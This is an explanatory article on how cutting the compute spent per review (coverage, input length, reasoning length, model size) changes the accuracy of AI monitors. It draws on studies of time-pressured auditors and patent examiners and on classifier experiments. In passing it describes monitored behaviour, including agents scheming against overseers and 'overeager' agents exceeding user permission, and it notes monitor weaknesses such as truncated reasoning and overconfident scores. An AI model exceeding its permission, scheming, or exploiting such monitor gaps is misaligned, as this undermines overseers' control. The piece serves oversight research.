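# How cutting the compute spent on each review changes the accuracy of AI monitors

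## What a review costs and how a monitor's accuracy is measured

An AI monitor is a model that reads what another AI system does and flags whatever looks harmful. The need for monitors grew with AI agents, which are language models that run shell commands, edit files, send messages and browse the web on someone's behalf, often for hours at a time. Nobody can read all of that, so the monitor reads it and either passes suspicious cases to a person or stops them itself.

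Running the second model also costs money. In its statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring its own models in training and testing uses roughly 20% as much compute as running them, though this varies widely between workloads. An operator with a smaller budget has to review fewer actions or spend less on each review. How much accuracy drops depends on what the operator cuts and how they measure accuracy, since the most familiar measure is nearly useless when almost every action is harmless.

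### From input to verdict

To have a monitor review an action, such as a shell command that deletes a directory, the operator puts the action into a prompt along with a rule about what counts as harmful, the user's request, and usually some or all of the transcript so far. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies cases where one agent may talk another into leaking a protected value. Its monitor's prompt contains the operator's instructions and the agent's history, lists some questions to check, and asks for reasoning and a suspicion score from 0 to 10. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper et al., 2026) defines a monitor as a model plus a prompt, so changing either one makes a different monitor. Its monitors read a finished transcript with the agent's private reasoning removed, write out their own reasoning, and end with a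 score from 1 to 10. A monitor flags an action or transcript when the score is above a set threshold, such as 6.

Sometimes a monitor gives no score because the model refuses or ignores the format. Storf and colleagues count such cases as a 5. A monitor that runs out of tokens (word pieces) halfway through its reasoning also gives no score, so anyone who cuts a monitor's budget should decide early whether a missing score means "flag" or "let through".

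A monitor can also skip the reasoning and answer in one word. The operator then calculates a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of "Unsafe" relative to "Safe" and, by default, flags anything above 0.5.

A monitor can review an action before or after it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that judges actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they run. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent is told why and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

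OpenAI's system for monitoring its own models reviews actions after they happen, so a deleted directory is already gone by the time a person reads the alert. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the system's five layers, from bottom to top: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and people.

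An agent has to wait while a blocking monitor reviews its action, so longer reasoning adds delay as well as expense. A monitor that reviews afterwards can reread the transcript as often as the operator will pay for, but it can only limit the damage from actions already taken. False alarms also have different consequences. In auto mode, Anthropic says, a false alarm leads to one retry. In a queue of alerts, a false alarm takes up someone's attention.

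### The price of one review

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a cost formula for models that grade other models' answers, and it carries over to monitors unchanged:

C = N × (p_in × T_in + p_out × T_out)

N is the number of reviews, T_in is the number of tokens the monitor reads in each review, T_out is the number it writes, and the two p's are the prices per token. N equals the number of actions, times the share that get any review, times the number of checks on each reviewed action.

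Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, a monitor that reads 20,000 tokens per action and writes 500 would cost 4 cents per action for reading and half a cent for writing, or $45,000 a day for a million daily actions. An input of 20,000 tokens is long but not unusual, since the transcripts in the two synthetic datasets of Storf and colleagues have medians of about 4,500 and 21,800 tokens.

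The formula leaves five things to cut.

| What the operator cuts | Term that shrinks | Example | Daily bill before | Daily bill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | N | Half of all actions instead of all | $45,000 | $22,500 |
| Material read | T_in | 5,000 tokens instead of 20,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| Reasoning length | T_out | 10 tokens instead of 500 | $45,000 | $40,100 |
| Model size | p_in and p_out | Claude Haiku 5.5 instead of Sonnet 5.5 | $45,000 | $2,250 |
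| Repeated checks | N | One check instead of three | $135,000 | $45,000 |

Shortening the reasoning saves little here, because the monitor reads forty times as much as it writes. Output costs five times as much per token as input on every Claude model in the list, so writing would cost as much as reading only if the monitor wrote a fifth as much as it read, which here is 4,000 tokens. When a monitor reasons at length about a single short command, the reasoning accounts for most of the cost. The switch to a cheaper model saves more than any other change in the table, though list prices are only a rough guide to compute, and Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens.

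The costs in the table are based on paying full price for every check, but an operator can often pay less through caching. A model has to process its whole input before it writes anything, and with caching the provider stores the result and resumes from it next time. Anthropic charges 5% of the normal input price for stored input on Sonnet 5.5, 2.5% on its top model, Claude Fable 5.2, and 10% on Haiku 5.5. Storing the input costs 25% more than the normal input price. It stays stored for five minutes, and each reuse restarts the five minutes. So the first of three checks on the same transcript costs 5.5 cents instead of 4.5, but the second and third cost about 0.7 cents each, for a total of 6.9 cents instead of 13.5.

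Caching also changes which cut saves the most money. In a second look that costs 0.7 cents, the 500 tokens of reasoning account for 0.5 cents, so shortening the reasoning would save much more than giving the monitor less to read.

A provider can reuse stored input only when the new prompt begins in exactly the same way, so the transcript has to come first and the part that varies last. Auto mode uses this layout. Its second, more careful check differs from the first only in the final instruction, so almost all of its input comes from the cache. Switching the interface's thinking setting on between the two checks would discard the stored transcript. Running all three checks at once also loses the discount, because the stored version isn't available until the first response has begun. As long as the agent never pauses for more than five minutes, a monitor that checks every action as it happens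 gets the discount almost automatically, because a transcript only grows at its end.

### Recall, false alarms and the base rate

Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Some publications give the miss rate instead, which is 100% minus recall. For example, Anthropic reports that auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% (a recall of 83%) of a set of real "overeager" actions, where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had allowed. The set held only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

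The share of alarms that are real depends on recall, the false positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful. Suppose an agent fleet takes 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor with 90% recall flags 90 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless actions, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and about 8% of alarms are real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 840 hours a day at the 1% rate and about 90 hours at the 0.1% rate.

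In general, with recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b, the share of alarms that are real is

r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is tiny, f largely determines what share of alarms are real. Raising recall from 90% to 100% in the first case would increase that share only from 0.9% to 1.0%. This is why Storf and colleagues say that the false positive rate determines whether a monitor is viable. Results on balanced test sets can mislead for the same reason. Half of the transcripts in Storf and colleagues' test set contain scheming (covert pursuit of a goal that the agent's overseers did not set). If a monitor had 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, about 99% of its alarms would be real on such a set, but only about 1% would be real in the fleet above. The share of real alarms therefore does not carry over from one setting to the other, although recall and the false positive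 rate do if the actions themselves are similar.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an even worse measure. A monitor that never flags anything is right about 999,900 of the million actions, so its accuracy is 99.99%. The monitor that catches 90 of the 100 harmful actions at a 1% false positive rate scores 99.0%, and the better one, with a 0.1% false positive rate, scores 99.9%. Both scores are below 99.99%, so an operator choosing by accuracy would pick the monitor that never flags anything.

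### Measures that allow for the threshold

Lowering the threshold makes the monitor flag more actions, both harmful and harmless, so recall and the false positive rate both rise. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis at every threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for one that separates the two perfectly.

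Most of that area lies at false positive rates too high for any operator to accept. Storf and colleagues count only the part of the curve below 20% and rescale it so that a perfect monitor still gets 1 and guessing gets 0.1. The best monitors from their search over models and prompts reach 0.85 to 0.87. This measure is better, but a 20% rate would still mean 200,000 false alarms a day in the example fleet, so even the smaller area mostly covers thresholds that are far too loose.

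A stricter measure is recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of harmful cases a monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag no more than, for example, 1% of harmless ones. Chegini and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B, to classify text as safe or unsafe after writing out its reasoning. At the default threshold, its recall was 76.9% and its false positive rate was 15.3%. At a false positive rate of 1%, its recall fell to 13.8%. The same base model answering without reasoning had a recall of 40.0% at that rate, even though it was less accurate overall. An operator choosing by accuracy would therefore have used more compute for a monitor that caught about a third as many harmful cases at the 1% rate. The study tested chat messages rather than agents' actions, so the sizes of these differences may not transfer.

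Recall is hard to measure at very low false positive rates. A monitor that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 has few possible thresholds. If more than 1% of harmless actions get the top score, the only threshold that meets a 1% limit is one that flags nothing. Chegini and colleagues found that recall at a 1% false positive rate fell to zero on several datasets when the models stated their confidence in words. Results were much better when the score came from token probabilities. The test set also has to be large. Half of Storf and colleagues' 7,500 test transcripts are harmless, so a measured false positive rate of 0.1% would be based on about four false alarms.

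### A worse monitor or a moved threshold

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions at a 1% false positive rate. The operator then shortens the monitor's reasoning, and recall drops to 80% while the false positive rate drops to 0.3%. The monitor may have become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, or it may distinguish them as well as before but flag less readily.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, has a rough test for this. Assume that the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is

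d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean. Before the cut, d′ was 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.61. After it, d′ is 0.84 + 2.75 = 3.59. The monitor separates the two groups about as well as it ever did, and lowering the threshold would bring the 90% back at no cost.

The opposite error, which is easier to miss, is to track recall alone and conclude that the cut did no harm. Suppose recall stays at 90% after the cut while the false positive rate rises to 3%. Then d′ has fallen to 3.16, and with the threshold back at a 1% false positive rate, recall would be only about 80%.

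In the fleet example, cutting false alarms from 10,000 to 1,000 while keeping recall at 90% requires a better monitor. If the operator only raises the first monitor's threshold, the same bell-curve arithmetic predicts that recall will fall to about 70%.

Recall on real scores can be lower than the bell-curve formula predicts. Based on the recall of Chegini and colleagues' reasoning classifier at its default threshold, the formula predicts a recall of roughly 29% at a 1% false positive rate, but measured recall was 13.8%. Both figures are averages over nine datasets, so the comparison is loose. Their explanation is that reasoning pushes scores towards the extremes, so the model's wrong verdicts also get near-certain scores and no threshold can separate them from its correct ones.

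So the operator has to run the old and new versions on the same labelled actions, keep the raw scores, set each version's threshold so that both flag the same share of harmless actions, and then compare recall. A monitor that answers only yes or no gives a single point on its curve, which is not enough for this comparison. The operator can get a score from the probability the monitor assigns to "yes", or move the threshold by changing the wording of the prompt, as Anthropic does when it instructs auto mode's first check to "err on the side of blocking".

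## What time pressure does to human auditors and other reviewers

Most measurements of how time pressure affects human reviewers' work come from financial auditing. An auditor checks a company's records, usually a sample of them, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts contain errors large enough to mislead investors. As in monitoring, a missed problem may never come to light. Mocadlo (2016) points out in *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks* that auditors who do less thorough work will therefore probably get away with it, while those who miss a deadline are certain to face consequences.

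### Budgets and deadlines

In *An Empirical Analysis Of The Effects Of Auditor Time Budget Pressure*, Margheim, Kelley and Pattison (2005) argue that researchers need to study budget pressure and deadline pressure on auditors separately. Budget pressure arises when a firm allots too few hours to a set of procedures, even though more time is available before the work is due. The auditor can then finish the work in the evening and leave the extra hours off the timesheet. Deadline pressure arises when the work has to end by a fixed date that is hard to meet, so the auditor has no spare hours to use.

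An AI monitor can face either a budget, such as a cap on tokens or daily spending, or a deadline, set by how long an agent's user will wait for a blocking monitor. Faster hardware makes the deadline easier to meet but may not help the monitor stay within its budget.

Laboratory studies have mostly imposed deadlines, because researchers can easily give auditors a task and vary the time allowed. Much of the evidence on time budgets comes from asking auditors what they do, or what they think a colleague would do. The experiments deserve more weight because researchers can count the errors that people missed.

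### Experiments in which accuracy fell

McDaniel (1990), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*, gave auditors a four-part inventory audit and varied how much time they had and how closely a written programme prescribed the steps. Perry (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*, explains that McDaniel scored effectiveness by multiplying the accuracy of the auditor's processing by the adequacy of the sample for each part, then adding the four results. With less time, auditors were more efficient but less effective. Accuracy and sample adequacy both fell, and because the score multiplies them, a 10% fall in each would lower it by 19%.

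*The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017), a review of this literature, reports that a structured programme made auditors more effective when they had plenty of time but did not prevent the decline when they had little. It did change what auditors left out. In earlier work by McDaniel that Mocadlo describes, auditors with a structured programme skipped some subtasks entirely and completed the others, while those with an unstructured programme tended to do part of each subtask and finish none. A supervisor can spot a skipped subtask fairly easily but may mistake a set of half-done subtasks for a finished audit.

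Time pressure can also harm work that the researcher or employer doesn't measure. Braun (2000) gave auditors a main task, recording evidence of possible misstatements in an inventory, and a secondary one, noticing features of the client that might indicate fraud. Perry reports that time pressure left performance on the main task unchanged but lowered it on the secondary one, so a test that scored only the main task would have missed the decline.

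Time pressure hurts performance more on harder tasks. Bowrin and King (2010), in *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, ran a field experiment in which 63 public accountants listed tests of a company's controls and, separately, possible causes of a pattern in its financial ratios. A shorter time limit made no difference on the simpler task but reduced performance on the more complex one.

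### Where some pressure helped

Glover (1997), in *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing*, found that time pressure improved auditors' judgements by reducing the dilution effect, which is the tendency of irrelevant information to pull a judgement towards the middle of the scale. Auditors first read eight short cases containing only relevant facts, and judged the risk that each client had misstated how much its customers owed. They then judged a long case that repeated the facts of one of the short cases and added irrelevant material. Glover measured dilution as the difference between an auditor's two judgements of the same facts. He suggested that auditors under time pressure had filtered out the irrelevant material to save time, so the relevant facts counted for more.

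Choo's *Auditors' Judgment Performance Under Stress* (1995) covered higher levels of pressure. According to a summary by Margheim and colleagues, moderate deadline pressure improved auditors' judgement because they ignored irrelevant cues, but heavier pressure made it worse because they ignored relevant cues too.

Psychologists already had a theory for this pattern. Yerkes and Dodson reported in 1908 that mice learning a difficult task under electric shocks did better as the shocks grew stronger, up to a point, and then did worse. Performance plotted against stress forms an inverted U. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that stress narrows the range of cues a person uses, and that peripheral cues are dropped first. This helps as long as the dropped cues are irrelevant. Pietsch and Messier add that mild pressure motivates people to try harder, while severe pressure makes them anxious. They also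 expect the peak to come earlier on complex tasks, so performance would start to decline at lower pressure on a hard audit than on an easy one.

The inverted U can fit almost any single result, because a researcher can attribute a rise in performance to moderate pressure and a fall to pressure past the peak. McDaniel argued that even the lowest pressure found in real auditing is already at the top of the curve, which would explain why she saw only a decline. Bowrin and King looked for an inverted U and did not find one. They explained that auditors who must justify their work are under some stress before anyone shortens the time. That may be true, but a manager can't use a curve whose peak moves this freely to predict whether the next cut will help or hurt. To test the inverted U, a researcher has to compare at least three levels of pressure on the same task.

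Easterbrook's point about the order in which people stop using cues is more useful. It implies that a cut helps only when there is irrelevant material to discard and the reviewer can identify it. Glover deliberately included irrelevant material in the long case.

A more recent experiment seems to contradict the idea that hurried auditors gather less evidence. In *Effect of Time Pressure and Professional Skepticism* (2025), 47 early-career auditors worked on a case, and those under time pressure were *more* likely to perform all the audit procedures. The small sample weakens this evidence, and beginners may follow a list more faithfully than experienced staff do. The outcome measured also differs from McDaniel's, since auditors can perform every procedure and still perform each one badly. Pietsch and Messier report that Asare, Trompeter and Wright (2000) found that time pressure reduced the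 extent and depth of auditors' testing but not its breadth.

The same experiment with 47 auditors varied whether participants were primed to be sceptical. Sceptical auditors were more likely to recommend correcting a distorted balance, and combining scepticism with time pressure also raised that likelihood. What reviewers are primed to look for may therefore affect their judgments under time pressure too.

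### What auditors cut first

Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2004), in *The Effect of Risk Misstatement*, studied two "reduced audit quality acts", accepting doubtful evidence and cutting short a sample that the auditor was supposed to test in full. The experiment varied the tightness of the time budget and the risk that the accounts contained a misstatement, and measured how likely auditors were to commit each act. Under a tight budget, higher risk made auditors less likely to commit only one of the acts, which Pietsch and Messier identify as cutting the sample short. Auditors sensibly saved testing time where they thought errors were unlikely, but higher risk did not have the same effect on their willingness to accept doubtful evidence.

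Mocadlo found that auditors were less sensitive to risk. Experienced auditors had a single time limit for two tasks, which they could do in either order. The objective task was to verify that the client had recorded its sales correctly, and the subjective one was to assess an accounting estimate. Most auditors did the objective task first, and a shorter limit lowered their performance only on the subjective task. For those who started with the subjective task, a shorter limit lowered performance evenly across both. Telling auditors that the estimate was high-risk didn't change the order they chose or the quality of their work on it.

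His explanation is that someone checking the work can easily tell whether an objective task is complete, but an auditor can meet the letter of the instructions for a subjective task with very little thought. For example, an auditor who needs this year's estimate can simply start from last year's, and someone checking the written evaluation won't see that the auditor saved time.

Auditors may also become more lenient about problems they have already found. Bennett (2012), in *Do Auditors' Perceptions of Materiality Change in Response to Approaching Deadlines*, asked auditors to rate the seriousness of a weakness in a client's financial controls that came to light well before the year-end deadline, close to it, or after it. Some auditors read that the late testing was their own fault, and others read that it was not. Close to the deadline, auditors at fault rated the weakness as less serious.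 Auditors at fault also wanted to retest fewer items and would tolerate a higher failure rate among them. Ratings of seriousness rose again after the deadline had passed.

This looks like the threshold shift described earlier for monitors. The auditors still saw the problem but set a higher threshold for calling it serious. A manager who noticed only that reports of serious weaknesses were falling might wrongly conclude that staff could no longer find them and needed training.

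People can avoid some of the damage if they know about the time limit in advance. Pietsch and Messier report that Low and Tan (2011) told some auditors about the time constraint during planning. These auditors performed better, especially when they were also instructed to devise more efficient procedures. They improved by shifting time towards the more effective tests rather than by working faster.

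### What auditors report about budgets

Surveys and hypothetical cases cover the behaviour that is hardest to stage in a laboratory, such as signing off on work that nobody did. Margheim and colleagues sent auditors a description of an upcoming audit with a moderate or high budget pressure and a moderate or high deadline pressure. In the high versions, the team had lost about 20% of its hours or 20% of its calendar time. The 135 people who replied estimated how the auditors in the story would behave. These are the averages that 61 senior auditors gave for the senior auditor in the case:

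| Pressure in the case | Highly effective | Highly efficient | Signs off too early | Underreports hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both moderate | 87% | 62% | 24% | 42% |
| High deadline pressure only | 76% | 83% | 38% | 31% |
| High budget pressure only | 74% | 73% | 36% | 68% |
| Both high | 48% | 84% | 44% | 52% |

Budget and deadline pressure both significantly lowered expected effectiveness, by similar amounts. Respondents expected significantly more of five of the six kinds of misconduct under budget pressure, including underreported hours, and of two under deadline pressure. Neither kind of pressure had a significant effect on expected premature sign-off by the senior auditor, although the table shows a rise. The individual figures are rough because each row has only 13 to 19 respondents, and they all reflect opinions about an invented colleague.

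Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, collected reports from practising auditors and found that misconduct increased sharply as budgets began to seem unattainable. If that is right, the first few cuts to a budget might do little damage, but another cut of the same size would then make people stop trying to do the job properly within the hours.

Underreporting also distorts the figures that managers would use to judge the budget. If staff do 50 hours of work and record 40, next year's budget of 40 looks adequate. Firms cannot rely on supervisors to correct the record either. In a study by Hyatt and Taylor (2013) that Pietsch and Messier cite, supervisors were less likely to report a false sign-off when the person responsible had been working under a tight budget.

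Studies of real audits, several of which Mocadlo cites, point in the same direction as most of the experiments, although no one assigned companies to tight or loose schedules at random. Companies audited in the busy season, when audit firms have the most clients per auditor, had larger unexplained accounting adjustments. After the US Securities and Exchange Commission shortened the filing period for some companies' annual reports, the quality of those companies' reported earnings fell, and they became more likely to have to restate their accounts.

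### Patent examiners

The best evidence from real work comes from the US patent office, where Frakes and Wasserman report that examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. The allotted time depends on pay grade, and each promotion cuts it by roughly 10% to 15%, according to Wasserman's written answers to the US Senate, *Responses to Questions for the Record*. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used those promotions as a natural experiment. They followed the same examiners from grade to grade, so differences between careful and careless people could not explain the results. But a promotion changes more than the time allowance, and a newly promoted examiner may also feel less need to prove their diligence.

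After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. According to a summary of the follow-up on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, examiners spent less time searching for earlier inventions. The additional patents seem to contain more mistakes, judging by later challenges in the United States and foreign offices' decisions on parallel applications. Applicants rejected by time-pressed examiners were no more likely to appeal.

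The errors went in one direction because officials presume by default that an application meets the requirements. An examiner has to find a reason to reject it, and one who runs out of time before finding a reason has to grant the patent.

The steady rate of appeals suggests that shorter reviews made examiners worse at telling valid applications from invalid ones, not just more lenient. Suppose an examiner who sees 100 invalid and 100 valid applications rejects 80 of the invalid ones and 10 of the valid ones, so that 11% of rejections are wrong. After a cut in time, the same examiner rejects 64 invalid and 8 valid applications, and 11% of rejections are still wrong. On the bell-curve measure from the previous section, d′ has fallen from 2.12 to 1.76. If the examiner had only become more lenient, d′ would have stayed at 2.12, and the examiner would have rejected about 4 valid applications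 along with the 64 invalid ones, so a smaller share of rejections would have been wrong. This reasoning assumes that appeals are a fair guide to wrongful rejections and that their rate held steady. Both assumptions are uncertain, but the result fits with examiners having searched less.

According to Jotwell's summary, Frakes and Wasserman also estimated that additional examination would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in the costs of prosecuting and litigating patents alone. Few reviews of any kind come with such an estimate, and without one it is hard to say whether a review's budget is too small.

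### People approving an AI agent's commands

In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, people and an AI monitor judged the same actions. Anthropic wanted to compare Claude Code's auto mode with its older mode, which asked the user to approve individual actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

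The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Adding the testers' verdicts to auto mode's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%, though people who saw fewer prompts might have read them more carefully.

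Repetition seems to have worn the testers down, though no one put them under unusual time pressure. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline might have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic gives no false positive rate for either the testers or auto mode in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from a different threshold for refusing. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use, which allows a rough estimate. If testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their d′ would be about 0.8. Auto mode's would be about 3.9, using the 0.4% false positive rate mentioned earlier. These figures come from different people and different commands, but the gap is so wide that a different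 threshold could hardly explain it.

The gap is probably smaller in practice. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not hurt them, and someone guarding their own company's database might read more carefully. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which probably favors an automated check. The study also comes from Anthropic, which makes auto mode and was about to make it the default. Anthropic still advises users to review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

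The same users can pay attention when the question seems worth it. They reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But many users found reviewing individual commands so tedious that they removed the review altogether, which in a monitor would mean cutting coverage to zero. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

### Which of these effects an AI monitor could share

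Limiting a monitor to 50 tokens of reasoning is fairly similar to the time pressure that makes auditors drop cues. The monitor still reads the whole transcript, as a hurried auditor may glance over a whole file, but it has little room to work out which parts matter. Giving the monitor less to read is different, because an auditor sees a document before deciding to ignore it. If a rule keeps only the last 5,000 tokens of a transcript, the monitor never sees the rest, however relevant it may be. The improvement Glover found would carry over only if the cut removed mostly irrelevant material, and cutting by position has no particular tendency to do that.

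A monitor whose prompt lists several questions may also run out of tokens after the first few and miss the rest, much as McDaniel's auditors skipped whole subtasks. Mocadlo's auditors put the task with clear answers first and gave too little attention to the one that needed judgement. An operator could accidentally produce the same result by listing easy format checks before a question about the agent's intentions. Braun's experiment is a reason to measure recall separately for each kind of harm, in case a cut in compute lowers recall for the other harms but not for the main one.

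A monitor's prompt can set a default like the patent office's, so the operator chooses which way the monitor errs when it has less opportunity to look. A monitor told to flag an action only if it finds evidence of harm will probably let more through, while one told to flag an action unless it finds evidence of safety would produce more false alarms.

Fatigue across cases does not carry over directly to AI monitors. A monitor that starts each review with a fresh prompt has no memory of the 50 harmless commands before it, which fits auto mode's flat rate. It may lose accuracy when a single transcript grows very long, but because it has to read so much at once. The motivational half of the inverted U has no obvious equivalent either. A monitor does not need added stress to concentrate, and unlike Bennett's auditors, it has no late testing of its own to excuse.

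A monitor doesn't have an auditor's reason to sign off on unfinished work, since no supervisor will mark it down for exceeding its hours. The underreporting of hours that distorts audit budgets can't happen either, because the provider bills for every token. But an operator can unintentionally produce something like a false sign-off by cutting the reasoning off halfway and forcing a score. A 2 out of 10 from an interrupted review looks the same as a 2 from a completed one unless the operator also records whether the monitor finished.

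## How much a monitor loses when its reasoning is shortened

An operator can shorten a monitor's reasoning by turning reasoning off, choosing a lower effort setting or capping the number of tokens. In published results, the effect on accuracy ranges from a large loss to a clear gain. Much of this variation depends on whether the information the monitor needs is stated in its input or has to be worked out, and on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

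### Switching reasoning off, turning it down or cutting it short

An ordinary language model reasons before its verdict only if the prompt asks it to, so the operator can ask for the verdict alone. A reasoning model is trained to write out its reasoning first. To skip this step, Chegini and colleagues started each response with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to the verdict.

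Many commercial models have an effort setting instead, with levels such as none, low, medium, high and max. A level does not correspond to a fixed number of tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the levels on GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and several open models. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, so the models did not stop early when a task was easy.

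A cap stops the model after a set number of tokens, and the model cannot adjust its reasoning to fit unless the prompt mentions the cap. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 models as judges, three of which always reason before they answer. A cap of 10 tokens would have cut those three off before they reached a verdict, so the researchers tested them only with a cap of 8,192.

Even a high token limit can leave reasoning unfinished. In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) ran a small reasoning model on 200 problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. By 10,000 tokens, 43.5% of the runs had not finished. Those runs gave the right answer 11.5% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the runs that finished. Some of this is specific to the model, which learned its reasoning by imitating a larger one, since models trained that way are known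 to get stuck in loops.

With a technique called budget forcing, a model still gives an answer when its reasoning is cut short. A program counts the tokens and, at the limit, inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model then answers from what it has worked out so far. When Oladri and colleagues did this on two easier sets of problems, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to reach 95% of the accuracy the model had without a limit. The 256-token figure is rough because each set had only 200 problems. For the harder of the two sets, the number of tokens needed could plausibly be anywhere from 256 to 4,096.

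The operator can also ask the monitor to keep its reasoning short. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a study of models that classify content as safe or unsafe, classification without reasoning took 0.019 seconds on average. Unrestricted reasoning added 171% to that time, while reasoning limited to one sentence added 35%. The longer reasoning brought little extra benefit. If an agent has to wait for the monitor, it is therefore sensible to try one-sentence reasoning before switching reasoning off.

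### Better accuracy with worse recall

The clearest evidence that reasoning can harm a monitor comes from an experiment by Chegini and colleagues, part of which appeared earlier as an example of misleading accuracy figures. They tested models on safety classification (deciding whether a user's message or an AI's response is safe) and hallucination detection (deciding whether an answer is supported by the documents supplied with the question). The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters and included ordinary language models, reasoning models and models fine-tuned (given extra training) for one of the tasks.

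The researchers ran each model with and without reasoning. They took the score from token probabilities both times, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reasoning.

| Model and task | Reasoning | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned, safety | On | 80.6% | 13.8% | 46.0% |
| | Off | 76.9% | 40.0% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, not fine-tuned, safety | On | 77.7% | 29.5% | 55.1% |
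| | Off | 80.0% | 31.8% | 57.4% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | On | 80.6% | 8.1% | 40.2% |
| | Off | 80.4% | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Lynx-8B, fine-tuned, hallucination | On | 83.0% | 35.4% | 60.5% |
| | Off | 71.9% | 46.5% | 59.0% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | On | 85.8% | 39.2% | 69.1% |
| | Off | 81.4% | 51.8% | 65.6% |

If the fine-tuned Llama classifier performed the same way on the example fleet with 100 harmful actions a day, it would catch 40 without reasoning and 14 with it, at the same false-alarm rate. That result looks less general when compared with the rest of the table. Before fine-tuning, the same model lost only about 2 points of recall when it reasoned, so most of the 26-point gap came from the extra training, which used examples with written-out reasoning. Training cannot be the whole explanation, though, because QwQ-32B, a reasoning model the researchers did not fine-tune, lost almost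 as much.

Reasoning also did little to improve accuracy on the safety task, where one of the two models without fine-tuning gained 0.2 points and the other lost 2.3. On hallucination detection, it raised accuracy much more and slightly improved recall at a 5% false positive rate for both models in the table. Whether reasoning was the better choice therefore depended on how strict the threshold was.

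Results on some datasets differ greatly from the averages. On CovidQA, a set of questions about the pandemic, QwQ-32B had 70.6% recall at a 1% false positive rate with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, its false positive rate on this set was only 2.4% even at the default threshold, so a stricter threshold reduced its recall only slightly. On FinanceBench, which has questions about companies' financial reports, QwQ-32B was 89.5% accurate with reasoning and 60.2% accurate without, not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

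### Why the threshold cannot remove the errors

To see how reasoning changed a model's scores, Chegini and colleagues stopped it after every reasoning token and recorded the verdict it would have given. In one example, the probability the model assigned to a harmless message being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all the false alarms, this probability rose steadily in every model they plotted.

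The scores for false alarms had to rise somewhat, because a harmless message counts as a false alarm only if its probability ends above 50%. The size of the rise is more informative, because a model that remained in doubt could have ended at 60%. Scores for the whole test set, which were not selected by outcome, show the same pattern. With reasoning, most scores from the fine-tuned Llama classifier were below 10% or above 90%, including those for wrong verdicts. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 30% and 70%.

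A likely explanation is that once the written reasoning has concluded that a message is unsafe, "Unsafe" is almost certain to be the next word, so the score no longer shows how close the case was. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes alarms scored between those values, but a mistaken alarm scored 0.99 stays.

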